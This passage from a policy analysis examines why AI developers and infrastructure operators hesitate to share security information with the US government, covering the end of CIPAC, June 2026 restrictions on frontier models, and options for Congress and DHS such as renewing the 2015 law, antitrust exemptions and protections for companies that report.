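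Companies' doubts come largely from how the government has treated them. Infrastructure operators felt blindsided when DHS ended CIPAC, CyberScoop reported. While DHS was preparing the replacement, one sector's representative told Cybersecurity Dive that the department had said "not a word" about it. A source told CyberScoop that Markwayne Mullin, who has since become Homeland Security secretary, sympathized with the operators and wanted to repair the relationship. Companies may also get less in return for sharing, because CISA now sends out fewer alerts, according to Daniel, who blamed cuts to staff and money.

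The events of June probably mattered more to frontier developers than anything that happened to CIPAC. Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the Anthropic order, and a legal technology company sued. A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous ability could reasonably expect the government to act on the report, possibly within days and with little explanation.

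Developers stayed in contact with the government afterward. Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, which shows that a developer may prefer to give officials its own account before they hear someone else's. The promise is poor evidence of trust, since the company had just seen what the government could do to its business.

Putting another department in charge would not necessarily help. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that commentators questioned the choice of the Treasury for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse because neither AI nor cybersecurity is one of its main areas of expertise. The Commerce Department has technical experts at CAISI, but it also enforces the export controls that developers fear. DHS has the reporting channel and years of contact with infrastructure operators, but CISA has fewer people to handle reports.

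### What Congress could settle

Congress could end the uncertainty over the 2015 law with a long renewal, and could also add jailbreaks, poisoned data and distillation to its definitions. Daniel would prefer that Congress first renew the current law for a medium term, so that lawmakers have time to write the AI provisions properly. That seems wiser than rushing new definitions into a defense bill, as long as the renewal lasts more than a few months.

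Antitrust is also a matter for legislation. In June, Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an antitrust exemption for organizations that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith and only for security purposes. It would also have covered some coordination to reduce those risks, which the 2015 law does not clearly cover. A House bill on a similar subject followed on July 23. The American Institute of Physics, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the bill and no action beyond its introduction. Neither proposal is known to have become law. Congress could also add a list of approved recipients for findings that export rules cover, which would help any kind of center.

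Congress could also put the exemption for closed meetings into a dedicated law. One Homeland Security secretary was able to abolish CIPAC, and ANCHOR-CI relies on an exemption that another secretary granted.

Lawmakers could go further and forbid agencies to use a report to punish the company that sent it, a rule similar to the firewall Hersman proposes for a classified center. This would settle only part of the dispute over who leads. The 2015 law already bars agencies from using indicators to regulate lawful activity, but the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release without needing a regulation. Officials who learn of a dangerous model will want to act, and most people would want them to. A developer's willingness to report therefore depends on whether it expects officials to check the evidence, explain their decision and reverse it if they are wrong.

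DHS could start building that confidence without waiting for Congress. FDD recommends that CISA publish clear rules on who may join ANCHOR-CI's councils and explain its decisions. For an AI-ISAC, the department could also publish which agencies receive a developer's report, how soon they receive it, and what they have done with earlier reports.
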